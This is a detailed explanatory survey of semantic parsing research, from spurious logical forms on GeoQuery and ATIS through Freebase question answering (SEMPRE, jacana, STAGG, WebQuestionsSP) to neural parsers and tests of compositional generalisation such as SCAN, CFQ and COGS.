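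A more lasting problem is the *spurious* logical form, which produces the right answer without expressing what the question means. Liang and colleagues found that their own system had learned that "sparse" refers to elevation. Alaska is both the most sparsely populated state and the one with the highest elevation, so a query for the highest state gives the right answer to a question about the sparsest. The error would show up in a question such as "What is the most sparsely populated state that borders Nebraska?", where the correct answer is Wyoming but the highest neighbour is Colorado.

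Numerical answers make such accidents much more common. Pasupat and Liang (2015), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, point out that a program can often reach the answer 2 by counting table rows that share some irrelevant property. Empty answers cause similar trouble. In Jobs, a set of 640 questions about job postings that Liang and colleagues also used, close to half of the queries returned nothing, so any other query without matches would have seemed correct for those questions.

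For Jobs, the researchers replaced the real database with 100 invented jobs that had randomly chosen properties. Some jobs unrealistically had several employers, but two different queries would almost never return the same set of jobs. *Toward Code Generation* (2021), a survey of the field, observes that a spurious logical form usually gives a wrong answer once the data change. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, applied the same idea to questions about Wikipedia tables. They generated fictitious versions of the tables, paid crowd workers to answer the questions again, and discarded logical forms that disagreed with the new answers. This ruled out 92.1% of the spurious forms. It required more labels, but workers could still provide them without knowing a formal language.

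Spurious programs remained a problem after the grammars fell out of use. Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, still call them the predominant challenge of learning from answers. Their method favours programs that translate the same phrase the same way across related questions. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (2023) instead discards candidate programs whose results differ greatly from those of the other candidates for the same question.

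Spurious forms can also make test scores less reliable. Zelle and Mooney's test, like execution accuracy, counted a query as correct if its result matched. A parser that takes "sparse" to mean "high" passes such a test whenever the highest place is also the sparsest. Zettlemoyer and Collins used a stricter test that required the whole logical form to be right. On GeoQuery, the choice of test made little difference for the one system that Liang and colleagues scored both ways (88.2% on logical forms and 88.9% on answers), but that system had learned from logical forms. A system trained only on answers gets no direct signal to distinguish a correct logical form from a spurious one that gives the same answer.

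### How hard were the tests?

By the mid-2010s, parsers scored around 90% on GeoQuery whether they learned from logical forms or from answers. Liang cautions that "the language is clean and the domain is limited". GeoQuery's 880 questions average 8.5 words and contain only 280 different words. Liang and colleagues' version of the database had 43 relations and operations, plus the names of places and other values. With so few options, a parser can learn what "capital" or "runs through" means from a modest number of examples.

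Many of the questions are also near-copies of one another. MacCartney lists 50 of the questions, and six have the form "what is the capital of …?" with a different state each time. A parser that already has the names of the states needs to learn that pattern only once. Some questions are intricate, such as "what states border states that border states that border states that border texas?", and answering them requires real compositional generalisation. But they repeat a few structures, and few people would ask them outside a test.

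The way the questions were collected also made them easier. Thompson and Mooney explain that the first 250 came from students in a German class, who knew only roughly what the database held. The next 221 came from homework in an introductory AI course, for which each student had to write five interesting questions with their logical forms. A question that the query language could not express was therefore unlikely to enter the collection, whereas users of the 1980s interfaces often asked for things the database did not contain.

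Even within these limits, some errors show how much the parsers relied on familiar patterns. Liang and colleagues examined 34 mistakes from one development run and attributed nine to their parser's tendency to make all queries look alike. It sometimes treated "state of Nevada" as a state that borders Nevada, because questions about bordering states were common in the training data. It could also answer a question about population density with the population.

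The other main test, ATIS, came from spoken requests for flight information. Its third version, ATIS-3, has 5,418 requests, and the language is much messier. MacCartney quotes "on may four atlanta to denver delta flight 257", which has no verb and puts the date first. A strict categorial grammar cannot handle such word order, so in 2007 Zettlemoyer and Collins added looser rules for combining phrases and inserting missing words. The parser learned a penalty for each rule, which discouraged unnecessary use.

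The best ATIS-3 result that Liang reports is 84.6%, from a semantic parser. However, ATIS requests are logically simpler than GeoQuery's. Most give an airline, two cities and perhaps a date or time, and the system has to find matching flights. Since the 1990s, speech researchers had done well on ATIS with *slot filling*, which picks out these details and enters them in a fixed set of fields, without analysing how the parts of a complicated question fit together.

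GeoQuery thus tested complex structure with a tiny vocabulary, and ATIS tested untidy language with simple structure. Neither tested a parser on relations missing from its training examples, and a new database still required a new set of questions. SEMPRE, a system from Liang's group, learned from answers how to query Freebase, which has far more relations. Its test set, WebQuestions, consisted of questions people had asked on the web without any database in mind.

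## What went wrong on large knowledge bases?

Freebase was a public knowledge base that anyone could edit. The company Metaweb launched it in 2007, and Google bought it in 2010. The copy that SEMPRE's developers used had 596 million facts about 41 million entities, connected by about 19,000 relations. One parser for Freebase could in principle answer questions about films, politicians and sports teams without a separate set-up for each subject, which the interfaces of the 1980s had never achieved.

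Early results were encouraging. In *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs*, Berant, Chou and colleagues (2013) first tested SEMPRE on Free917, a set of 917 questions that other researchers had written about Freebase's relations. SEMPRE learned only from answers and got 62% of the test questions right, while the best earlier system, which had learned from full logical forms, got 59%. This suggested that a system could learn from answers, which are easier to collect than logical forms, even with thousands of relations.

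### How SEMPRE matched words to relations

A few hundred training questions can cover GeoQuery's vocabulary, but Freebase has 19,000 relations, too many to cover with a training set of practical size. SEMPRE therefore got much of its vocabulary from the web. Its developers started with 15 million short statements that another program had extracted from web pages, such as "Obama was also born in August 1961", and matched the names in them to Freebase entries.

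SEMPRE's developers listed the pairs of entities that occurred with each phrase. "Born in" occurred with Barack Obama and Honolulu, for example. Freebase's PlaceOfBirth relation connects the same pair, so it is a possible match for the phrase. The more pairs a phrase and a relation share, the stronger the match. The developers also separated phrases by the types of things they connect, because "born in" followed by a date should lead to DateOfBirth instead. The evidence was noisy, and "born in" even shared four pairs with the relation for the date a marriage ended. SEMPRE kept such weak matches as candidates and used a log-linear model, trained on answers, to choose among them.

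This method, called *alignment*, is little help when the question's wording is vague. In "Which college did Obama go to?", the word "go" could refer to almost anything. SEMPRE's second method, *bridging*, ignores such words and looks at what the rest of the question refers to. "College" gives the set of universities and "Obama" gives a person, so bridging proposes every relation that can connect a university with a person. One of them is Education, which produces the logical form

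Type.University ∩ Education.BarackObama

Here Education.BarackObama is the set of everything the Education relation connects to Obama, and the overlap contains only the universities. Bridging can also start from a single entity. For "What is the cover price of X-men?", its candidates are the relations that a comic book can have, including the rare one for cover prices.

### WebQuestions

People wrote the Free917 questions while looking at Freebase's relations, so the questions tended to fit the database. Berant and colleagues wanted more natural questions. They began with "Where was Barack Obama born?", removed part of it, and used Google's search-suggestion service to fill the gap. They repeated this with each new question until they had a million. They kept only questions that began with a word such as "what" or "who" and contained exactly one named entity.

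They then sent 100,000 randomly chosen questions to crowd workers, who earned three cents per question. The workers had to pick the answer from the entity's Freebase page or mark the question as unanswerable. At least two workers gave identical responses for 6,642 questions, and the released dataset, WebQuestions, has 5,810. Its questions contain 4,525 different words, about 16 times as many as GeoQuery's.

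SEMPRE's accuracy on the WebQuestions test set was 31.4%, with partial credit for incomplete answers, and its developers later revised the figure to 35.7%. Their experiments on development data show how much the source of the questions mattered:

| Source of candidate relations | Free917 accuracy | WebQuestions accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | 38.0% | 30.6% |
| Bridging only | 66.9% | 21.2% |
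| Both | 71.3% | 32.9% |

Many Free917 questions are about rare relations. Web text seldom mentions these relations, but they connect distinctive types of things, so bridging finds them easily. WebQuestions has popular relations that people describe in many ways, and neither method handled those well.

### Why the answers were wrong

The wording of a question often gives little indication of the relation it needs. The Free917 question "What genre is Doonesbury?" practically contains the name of its relation, ComicGenre. In WebQuestions, "What music did Beethoven compose?" needs the relation MusicGenre, but the word "genre" does not appear and "compose" suggests a list of works. Bridging could not reliably find the right relation, because common types take part in too many relations. For "What did Charles Babbage make?", SEMPRE chose a relation that can apply to a person but was wrong for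 the question.

Entity linking was also much harder. In "Where did the battle of New Orleans start?", SEMPRE took "New Orleans" as the entity, so its query was about the city instead of the battle. Even a familiar name like "United States" matched 231 entries. On Free917, a hand-made list of 1,100 names had removed most of this difficulty.

Even a perfect query fails if the database lacks the fact. West, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2014), in *Knowledge Base Completion via Search-Based Question Answering*, measured the gaps for the roughly 3 million people in Freebase and for the 100,000 whom Google's users looked up most:

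| Information | Missing, all people | Missing, 100,000 most searched |
|---|---|---|
| Profession | 68% | 24% |
| Place of birth | 71% | 13% |
| Nationality | 75% | 21% |
| Education | 91% | 63% |
| Parents | 94% | 77% |
| Children | 94% | 80% |

Some people have no children, so the figure for children overstates the gap, but everyone has parents and a place of birth. Suppose someone asks where Michael Jackson, the English beer writer, was born. The parser has to choose him over the singer and then select PlaceOfBirth. If his entry has no birthplace, the query returns nothing, although the answer, Leeds, is on the web.

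Missing facts could also make a parser choose the wrong query. SEMPRE learned to avoid logical forms with empty results, because people usually ask questions that have answers. This helped overall, as accuracy on the WebQuestions development data fell from 32.9% to 28.0% without the features that measured the size of the result. But when the right query returns nothing because a fact is missing, the parser tends to favour a wrong query that returns something. WebQuestions understates this problem, since its workers could set aside questions that Freebase could not answer.

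Some questions have no good equivalent in the *schema*, the database's fixed list of types and relations. Berant and colleagues give the example "What is James Madison most famous for?" A reasonable answer is that he wrote the Bill of Rights. The workers could choose answers only from his Freebase page, and they chose "President of the United States". A query for the offices he held would count as correct but would be spurious. Better parsing can't fix this, because the schema has no relation for what the person wants to know.

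### A classifier without logical forms

In the year after SEMPRE appeared, it was matched by a much simpler system, Xuchen Yao and Benjamin Van Durme's jacana-freebase, which answers questions without writing a query. For "who is the brother of justin bieber?", it fetches the part of Freebase around Justin Bieber, usually hundreds or thousands of connected entries. A classifier then decides separately whether each entry is an answer. It uses combinations of features, such as a question that begins with "who" and an entry that is a person, and learns a weight for each combination in training.

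Yao and Van Durme (2014), in *Information Extraction over Structured Data*, reported that their information extraction system, jacana, outperformed the semantic parsers by about 34% in relative terms, but it had answered only 80% of the test questions. They then worked with Jonathan Berant, one of the developers of the semantic parser SEMPRE, to compare the two systems directly. In *Freebase QA*, Yao, Berant and Van Durme (2014) made jacana answer every question and gave both systems partial credit. SEMPRE scored 35.7% and jacana 35.4%, which is not a significant difference.

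The similar averages conceal different results on individual questions. The table divides the 2,032 test questions by which system got them right, first counting only exact answers and then any answer with an F1 of at least 0.5:

| | Exactly right | F1 of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems | 153 (8%) | 429 (21%) |
| SEMPRE only | 383 (19%) | 321 (16%) |
| jacana only | 136 (7%) | 366 (18%) |
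| Neither system | 1,360 (67%) | 916 (45%) |

SEMPRE answered 536 questions exactly right, and jacana only 289. A query returns one definite set, whereas jacana evaluates entries one at a time and can include extra ones. SEMPRE was clearly better for someone who needs a complete and correct list, and the tie in average scores understates this advantage. On the looser standard, jacana was slightly ahead, 795 questions to 750.

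The systems were otherwise similar. Neither had a clear advantage on longer questions or on any type of question word. They had also learned similar associations. Jacana gave a high weight to the verb "die" combined with an entry for a cause of death, and SEMPRE gave one to the phrase "die from" combined with the relation CauseOfDeath. But only SEMPRE had access to the result of the complete query, which it used to reject logical forms that returned nothing.

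Yao and colleagues concluded that with the move to Freebase the vocabulary had grown but "compositionality and complexity decreased". SEMPRE could count, find the largest item and combine several conditions. GeoQuery had required all of these abilities, but WebQuestions rarely did. Most of its questions have five to eight words, and the collection method limited each question to one named entity. Many ask for a single property of that entity, and a system can answer them by finding the right neighbour in the database. Parsing therefore had little chance to help with the questions people commonly typed into a search engine, and the comparison doesn't show that it is useless for complicated ones. Yao and colleagues advised researchers to collect more complicated questions, but for anyone building a useful product, the simplicity of ordinary questions was a reason to choose the simpler system.

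### Building queries in stages

A group at Microsoft responded with a parser that was designed around the structure of Freebase. Their system, STAGG, treats a query as a small graph with blanks that has to match part of the knowledge base. Yih, Chang and colleagues (2015), in *Semantic Parsing via Staged Query Graph Generation*, explain it with the question "Who first voiced Meg on Family Guy?" STAGG builds the query step by step:

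| Step | Addition to the query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the main entity | Family Guy, the television show | – |
| Choose the main relation | its cast, then the actor in each role | all the show's actors |
| Add a condition | the character is Meg Griffin | Lacey Chabert and Mila Kunis |
| Add a condition | the earliest start date | Lacey Chabert |

This order reduces the search because once STAGG has chosen Family Guy, it can ignore every relation that does not apply to it. STAGG considers up to ten possible main entities, in case the most likely one is wrong. To choose the main relation, it uses a neural network that converts the question and each candidate relation into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. The network can therefore match a relation to wording that never occurred with it in training. A candidate can also be a sequence of relations. A word like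 "grandparent" requires this because Freebase has only a relation for parents, which the query has to apply twice.

STAGG's average F1 on WebQuestions was 52.5%, against 45.3% for the best earlier system, which shows that a system that writes queries could do much better than both SEMPRE and jacana. The result is weaker evidence that complex queries were the reason, because a version of STAGG whose queries had an entity and a main relation but no further conditions scored 51.8%. Such a query was enough to answer half of the training questions exactly. Entity linking contributed more than the extra conditions did. The full system's score dropped to 48.4% when the researchers replaced its entity linker with Freebase's own search service.

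Yih and colleagues also examined 100 questions for which STAGG had not produced a fully correct query. In 35 cases STAGG had chosen the wrong main relation, in 23 the query's conditions were wrong or missing, and in 8 the entity was wrong. The remaining 34 were problems with the labels, such as a list of Bob Dylan's songs that contained only one song. Matching words to relations was still the largest source of the system's own errors, and faulty labels lowered every system's score on WebQuestions.

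### Labelled queries

The Microsoft group replaced those labels in *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Yih, Richardson and colleagues, 2016). Five people who knew Freebase's design went through all 5,810 questions and built a SPARQL query for each one where possible. They picked the main entity, then the relation, then any further conditions, and an interface assembled the query from their choices. They produced 4,737 complete queries, and the resulting dataset is WebQuestionsSP.

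The researchers then trained STAGG in two ways. One version learned from answers and favored any query whose result was close to the correct answer. The other gave no credit to a query that was inconsistent with the annotator's, even if its result was correct.

| Training labels | Average F1 | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 66.8% | 58.8% |
| Queries | 71.7% | 63.9% |

The gain of about 5 points came largely from excluding spurious logical forms. For "what are the songs that justin bieber write?", a system that learned from answers could pick the relation for songs an artist has recorded instead of the one for songs a composer has written. The two lists overlap, so the wrong query often gets partial credit. But on GeoQuery, learning from answers had worked about as well as learning from logical forms. Yih and colleagues suspect the size of Freebase explains the difference,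 because a large database has many more paths that happen to lead from the entity in the question to the right answer.

Labelling questions with queries also took less time than people had assumed. One expert labelled 50 questions with both queries and answers, and needed an average of 21 seconds to build a query but 82 seconds to find the answers on the Freebase website, because some questions have long lists of answers. About 94% of the query labels and 92% of the answer labels were correct, compared with 66% of the crowd workers' original answers. But the time comparison involved only one expert and 50 mostly simple questions. Crowd workers at three cents a question might still have cost less than an expert, and the researchers had not yet built an interface that crowd workers could use to write queries.

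These results support using logical forms as training data, but they are weaker evidence for the broader claim that ordinary questions need semantic parsing. The increase from 52.5% in 2015 to 71.7% in 2016 was mostly due to changes in the test. STAGG's original output scored 60.3% on the questions that stayed in, and corrected answers accounted for much of the rest. The annotators could not write a complete query for the other 1,073 questions, 18.5% of the total. Some were unclear, such as "where did romans go?" Others asked for things outside Freebase's scope, such as "where to watch tv online for free in canada?" A system that searched web pages could at least attempt the second kind. WebQuestionsSP left out both kinds, so later scores on it cover only questions that annotators had been able to translate into queries.

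### The closure of Freebase

Google announced in December 2014 that it would close Freebase and help move its contents to Wikidata, a similar project run by the foundation behind Wikipedia. Google's Jason Douglas (2014) explained in *Announcement* that Wikidata was growing fast, had an active community and was better suited to lead an open knowledge base. Freebase stopped accepting edits on 31 March 2015. Google had planned to turn off the programming interfaces that summer but kept them running until 2 May 2016, when Douglas (2016) announced the shutdown in *So long and thanks for all the data!*

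The closure affected the two kinds of system differently. SEMPRE ran its queries on its own copy of the data, which Google continued to offer for download. Jacana fetched the facts around each entity from a Google service called the Topic API, and Douglas had confirmed that the planned replacement would not offer that kind of retrieval.

Moving a parser from Freebase to Wikidata was difficult because the two databases had different schemas. Freebase had about 37,700 relations and Wikidata about 1,800. *From Freebase to Wikidata* (Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2016) reports that volunteers had matched only about 360. Even matching relations could have different structures. Freebase recorded Barack Obama's presidency as an extra entry that connected him, the office and the dates. Wikidata connects Obama directly to the office and attaches the dates to that statement. A parser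 that had learned to write Freebase queries therefore had to learn new names and new query patterns for the same English questions. The same problem had made the interfaces of the 1980s so expensive to move to new databases.

The facts did not transfer automatically either. Wikidata's editors wanted a source for each statement, which Freebase usually had not stored. They also doubted the quality of Freebase's data, which classified the city of Boston as a person, for example. Google's team therefore built a tool that let volunteers approve facts one at a time. By January 2016, volunteers had made about 90,000 decisions on a backlog of more than 14 million statements.

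Researchers found it easier to keep using the old data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, counted about 30 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested systems on WebQuestionsSP or a harder set derived from it. *KBQA-R1* (2025) uses three test sets, all based on Freebase, and *GRISP* (2026) uses its own running copy of Freebase for testing.

One advantage of storing queries instead of answers was that the answers could stay up to date. Yih and colleagues had pointed out that the answer to "Who does Chris Hemsworth have a baby with?" might change, but the query would not. That advantage disappeared when Freebase stopped changing. For "Who is the president of Peru now?", the answer in WebQuestionsSP is still Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, so a system that names the current president loses marks. Zhang and colleagues checked 100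 of the dataset's questions and judged only 52% of the answers correct. Some of the others were wrong from the start, such as "2005" for a question about where Andy Murray started playing tennis.

Several groups have converted the questions to Wikidata. For *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less* (2023), software converted about 60% of WebQuestionsSP and one of the researchers converted the rest by hand. *Facts as Experts* (2020) needed a Wikidata fact that directly connected an entity in the question to the answer, and found one for only 1,388 of 2,798 training questions.

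## What changed when neural networks replaced the grammar?

STAGG used a neural network to match questions with relations, but a fixed procedure still determined how it assembled a query. In 2016, Dong and Lapata's *Language to Logical Form with Neural Attention* and Jia and Liang's *Data Recombination for Neural Semantic Parsing* presented parsers without such a procedure. Both papers treated semantic parsing as translation from English into logical forms, and used the kind of network that had recently succeeded at translating between human languages.

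### Parsing as translation

A *sequence-to-sequence* network has two parts. The encoder reads the question word by word and converts it into lists of numbers. The decoder then writes the logical form one token at a time, where a token is a name, a bracket or another symbol. At each step it gives every possible token a probability that depends on the question and on the tokens so far. The probability of a complete logical form y₁ … yₙ for a question q is the product of these steps:

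p(y₁ … yₙ | q) = p(y₁ | q) × p(y₂ | y₁, q) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, q)

Training adjusts the network's weights to make the annotated logical forms more probable. The network needs no dictionary entry that pairs "border" with a relation, and no rule about how a verb combines with a noun phrase. Dong and Lapata used the same program to generate Prolog queries about jobs and lambda-calculus queries about flights, changing only the training data.

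Two additions made this work on small datasets. The first, *attention*, scores each word of the question whenever the decoder writes a token, so that the most relevant words influence that token most. Without attention, the accuracy of Dong and Lapata's basic parser on GeoQuery fell from 84.6% to 72.9%. The second was a way to handle names. About 92% of the city names in GeoQuery's training questions occur fewer than four times, too few for a network to learn them reliably. Dong and Lapata replaced names and numbers with placeholders before parsing and restored them afterwards. Jia and Liang let the decoder copy words from the question, which raised their parser's accuracy from 74.6% to 85.0%.

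| Parser | Method | GeoQuery accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zettlemoyer and Collins, 2005 | grammar | 79.3% |
| Liang and colleagues, without hand-picked words | grammar | 87.9% |
| Best grammar-based system in Dong and Lapata's table | grammar | 89.0% |
| Dong and Lapata, basic version | neural | 84.6% |
| Dong and Lapata, tree version | neural | 87.1% |
| Jia and Liang, original training data | neural | 85.0% |
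| Jia and Liang, recombined training data | neural | 89.3% |

Some of these figures are for correct logical forms and others are for correct answers, and on a test set this small, one or two points is only a handful of questions. The neural parsers had roughly caught up with the grammars, though Liang and colleagues' system still scored over 91% with its hand-picked words. The new method's main advantage was that it took much less work to build.

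Jia and Liang's best result also depended on a grammar, but they used it to create training examples. Their program might take "what is the highest mountain in ohio?" and replace "ohio" with "states border texas" from another question. It would make the matching change to the logical form, giving the network a correctly labelled example of a query inside a query. This grammar didn't have to cover everything users might ask, as a grammar that parses questions does. It only had to produce correct examples, from which the network learned to handle other questions.

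### What the grammar had guaranteed

A grammar-based parser can write only what its rules produce, so its brackets always match and its entry for "border" contributes the same piece of logical form in every question. A sequence-to-sequence parser guarantees neither. Dong and Lapata note that their basic decoder had to memorise which brackets belong together. Their tree version avoids this by writing the outermost level first, with a marker wherever a bracketed part belongs, and then filling in each part. Jia and Liang's program instead added missing brackets to the end of the output, and on GeoQuery it skipped any query that caused an error when executed.

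*Constrained decoding* is a more general solution. A separate program tracks which tokens could legally come next, and the decoder must choose from these. If the output so far is "start time", for example, the program might allow "of" but not "in" or the marker that ends the output. The result is always well formed, though it can still be the wrong query.

In *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers*, Shin, Lin and colleagues (2021) combined this technique with GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its *prompt*, the text it has to continue. But it had been trained mainly on ordinary writing, and a particular parser's notation was unlikely to be common on the web. The researchers therefore had GPT-3 paraphrase each request into controlled English, which a grammar then mechanically converted into a query. For example,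 a question about which meetings on 2 January Alice is attending becomes "meeting whose date is jan 2 and whose attendee is alice".

Warren and Pereira had expected CHAT-80's users to learn a restricted English, but here the language model translated what users typed into restricted English for them. A developer still had to write a grammar for each application, but the grammar only had to cover the restricted English, not everything a user might type.

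The researchers tested the method on Overnight, a set of 13,682 questions about eight subjects, such as calendars and recipes. They gave the system 200 training examples per subject and put up to 20 of the most relevant ones in each prompt. These are GPT-3's average accuracies over the eight subjects, on samples of the test questions:

| | Output in controlled English | Output as a logical form |
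|---|---|---|
| With constraints | 77% | 66% |
| Without constraints | 63% | 51% |

On the full test sets, GPT-3 with both techniques averaged about 77% using 200 labelled examples. An earlier neural parser averaged 62% with the same 200 examples and 80% with the full training sets of 640 to 3,535 examples. GPT-3 therefore came close to the fully trained parser with far fewer labelled examples. The gains in the table overstate the value of the constraints, because the constrained versions also used beam search, while the unconstrained ones took the most probable token at each step.

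The benefit of controlled English depended on the model's training data. In December 2021, Shin and Van Durme, in *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained On Code*, repeated the experiment with Codex, an OpenAI model whose training data included code from GitHub. On 100 calendar questions, Codex scored 86% with either controlled English or logical forms, while GPT-3 scored 81% with controlled English and 68% with logical forms. On the full test sets, controlled English scored slightly higher than logical forms, 78.5% to 75.0%. Constraints still raised Codex's accuracy on logical forms, from 80% to 86% with beam search and from 73% to 75% without it.

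### Familiar parts in new combinations

The most serious objection to neural parsers is that they lack compositional generalisation, the ability to interpret new combinations of familiar words. A grammar with entries for "jump" and "twice" can interpret "jump twice" even if nobody has shown it that phrase. Constraints cannot give a parser this ability. Philosophers and psychologists had been making a similar objection to neural networks as models of the mind since the 1980s. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers built three tests to measure the problem.

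*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. In one experiment, the training data included "run", "run twice" and many other commands, but "jump" only on its own. The network was then tested on commands such as "jump twice", which should become JUMP JUMP. The best of 180 network designs got 1.2% of these commands right. Another experiment trained networks on commands that needed at most 22 actions and tested them on commands that needed 24 to 48.

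The same networks did well when the new commands resembled the ones they were trained on. When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random into training and test sets, the best network scored 99.8%. A network with a different design reached 90.3% on new commands with "turn left", apparently because the action for a left turn occurs in many other commands, such as "walk left". For "jump", the networks needed many more examples than a person would. After training on eight different commands that combined "jump" with other words, accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands was 38.3%, and after 32 it was 88.4%.

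*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced CFQ, a more realistic test with 239,357 computer-generated questions and their SPARQL queries for Freebase. In the paper's example, a network that has seen "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" has to handle "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", a new combination of familiar parts.

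CFQ's designers measured how new the combinations are. They recorded which rules had generated each question and how the rules fitted together. If pₖ is the share of combination k in the training data and qₖ its share in the test data, the divergence between the two sets is

D = 1 − Σ pₖ^0.1 qₖ^0.9

This is 0 if both sets contain the same combinations in the same proportions, and 1 if they have none in common. Because the exponent on pₖ is small, whether a combination occurs in training matters more than how often. A training share of 1% still gives a factor of 0.63, compared with 0 for a combination that never occurs. The designers chose training and test sets with a divergence of about 0.7 between combinations and, by a similar formula, at most 0.02 between individual rules. A typical mistake on these sets was to leave out part of the question, such as "female" in "Which female Spanish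 film producer was M3's spouse?"

The third test, *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020), uses ordinary statements and requires a meaning representation that is not tied to a database. The training data include "A hedgehog ate the cake" and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog", so the network has to interpret "hedgehog" as an object after seeing it only as a subject. Of the 21 kinds of new combination in COGS, 18 put a familiar word in a familiar structure, and the other three use a new structure. In one of those three, the training data contain "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where "on the plate" describes the object, and the test contains "The cake on the table burned", where "on the table" describes the subject.

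These were the first results:

| Test | Familiar kinds of example | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new commands with "jump" | 99.8% | 1.2% |
| SCAN, longer action sequences | 99.8% | 20.8% |
| CFQ | 97–99% | 15–19% |
| COGS | 96–99% | 16–35% |

(The SCAN figures are for the best network in each experiment.)

Nearly all the successes on COGS came from familiar structures, because accuracy on new ones was close to zero. A network five times as large did no better. Kim and Linzen contrast these networks with Boxer, a rule-based parser whose design lets it generalise to new structures.

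The tests have weaknesses. A reply to Lake and Baroni, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *ReCOGS* (2023) shows that incidental details of the notation in COGS have a large effect on scores, so a low score is weaker evidence of a failure to understand meaning. Notation does not explain all the errors, though. COGS numbers its variables by word position, so longer sentences require numbers that the network may never have written. Kim and Linzen found that wrong numbers alone accounted for only 0.5% of the errors on deeply nested sentences, while in 90% of the errors the network had stopped too early.

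All these networks were also trained from scratch. They had to learn both the task and the language from a few thousand to about a hundred thousand examples, whereas a person who hears "jump twice" already knows English.

### Better training and better prompts

*Meta-learning* trains a network on many small tasks with different rules, so that it learns to work out the rules of a new one. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), such methods exceed 70% accuracy on the hardest parts of SCAN and COGS. Some other methods come close to 100%, but they need extra training data or specialised designs that nobody has shown to work beyond such tests. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports one of the highest SCAN scores, 99.59%, with a network trained on random artificial grammars and never on SCAN. The network receives a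 specification of SCAN's grammar during the test, so the result shows that it can apply rules it is given, not that it can discover them.

The most striking improvement came from *least-to-most prompting*, in which a language model breaks a problem into simpler ones and solves them in order. For SCAN, it might split "jump twice and walk left" into "jump twice" and "walk left", then combine the two action sequences. *Towards Compositionally Generalizable Semantic Parsing in Large Language Models* (Mannekote, 2024) reports that a version of Codex scored 16% on SCAN when its prompt showed ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and at least 99% with least-to-most prompting and 14 examples. Some earlier systems that combined networks with symbolic rules had needed about 15,000 examples for similar scores.

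CFQ and COGS have more varied sentences, which are harder to divide. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) therefore has the model analyse the grammar of each sentence first. The method uses that analysis to select relevant examples for the prompt, and the model then solves the parts one after another. The method was competitive with earlier approaches while using less than 0.1% of the training data as examples.

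Making models larger helped less on its own. In a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues, as summarised by Mannekote, larger models did not generalise better after *fine-tuning* (further training on the task). Larger models did improve when they learned from examples in the prompt, but they still did worse than much smaller fine-tuned ones. Yao and Koller found in 2022 that the encoders of two language models fully captured the structure of a sentence, but the decoders did not use all of that information.

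### How much of the gap remains?

In May 2026, Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, published new scores for two open language models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, in versions with 7 and 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on correct outputs, then in some versions added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its finished output. The table compares the range of their scores with the best early networks:

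| Test of new combinations | Early networks | Fine-tuned language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CFQ, hardest sets | 18.9% | 79–84% |
| SCAN, new commands with "turn left" | 90.3% | 69–79% |
| SCAN, longer action sequences | 20.8% | 12–23% |
| GeoQuery, new query patterns | – | 50–78% |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | – | 28–46% |

Most of the gap on CFQ has closed, but the gap on SCAN's longer sequences has hardly changed for models used in this way, even though they are far larger than the networks of 2017. The best Llama version got only 23% of sequences completely right, but it followed the right pattern at 92% of positions on average, so many of the wrong outputs were close. Reinforcement learning mainly helped the models put their best output first. When a model had ten attempts at each command, it got about 24% of commands right at least once, with or without reinforcement learning.

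The GeoQuery scores support the earlier suspicion that the standard test was easy because so many questions were alike. The neural parsers of 2016 scored 85% or more on that test, but much larger models score only 50–78% when the test requires query patterns absent from training. Fu and Liu also report 81–84% on COGS, but it is unclear which test set that score refers to. They list 3,000 test examples, which is the size of the ordinary test set, on which the early networks scored 96–99%. The original set of new combinations has 21,000 examples.

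Handling new structures also remains an active research problem. SLOG, a 2023 successor to COGS, tests 17 kinds of new structure, where COGS tested three. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) describes SLOG as the current standard test. SLOG's training data contain no relative clauses, such as "that the dog saw", and no questions with words like "who", but its test data contain both.

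These results do not show what the strongest models can do, because Fu and Liu's models date from 2024 and are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Some pessimistic statements rest on even older evidence. *CompoST* (2025) describes "a consistent difficulty with systematic generalization" across network designs, but the results it cites include those for BERT, a language model from 2018, and for networks trained only on artificial tasks.

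A high score from a leading model is also hard to interpret. The tests keep certain combinations out of the training data, but a model trained on much of the web has already been exposed to "hedgehog" as an object and relative clauses of every kind, so the combinations are no longer new to it. Its training data may also include the test itself. SCAN has been on GitHub since its publication, and Codex was trained on code from GitHub. Memorisation is unlikely to explain Codex's success on SCAN, though, because a model that had memorised the answers should have scored more than 16% with the other prompt.

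That difference between 16% and 99% also shows how much prompt design affects scores. A model may score low because the prompt is poor, not because it lacks the ability, and a high score may depend on examples chosen by someone who knew how the commands were built and where to divide them.

### Does a parser need a grammar?

*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) argues that passing these tests requires a parser with built-in compositional structure. It points out that most of COGS only requires filling familiar templates with new words, whereas people can also interpret new structures after limited experience. The early results on new structures fit this argument well.

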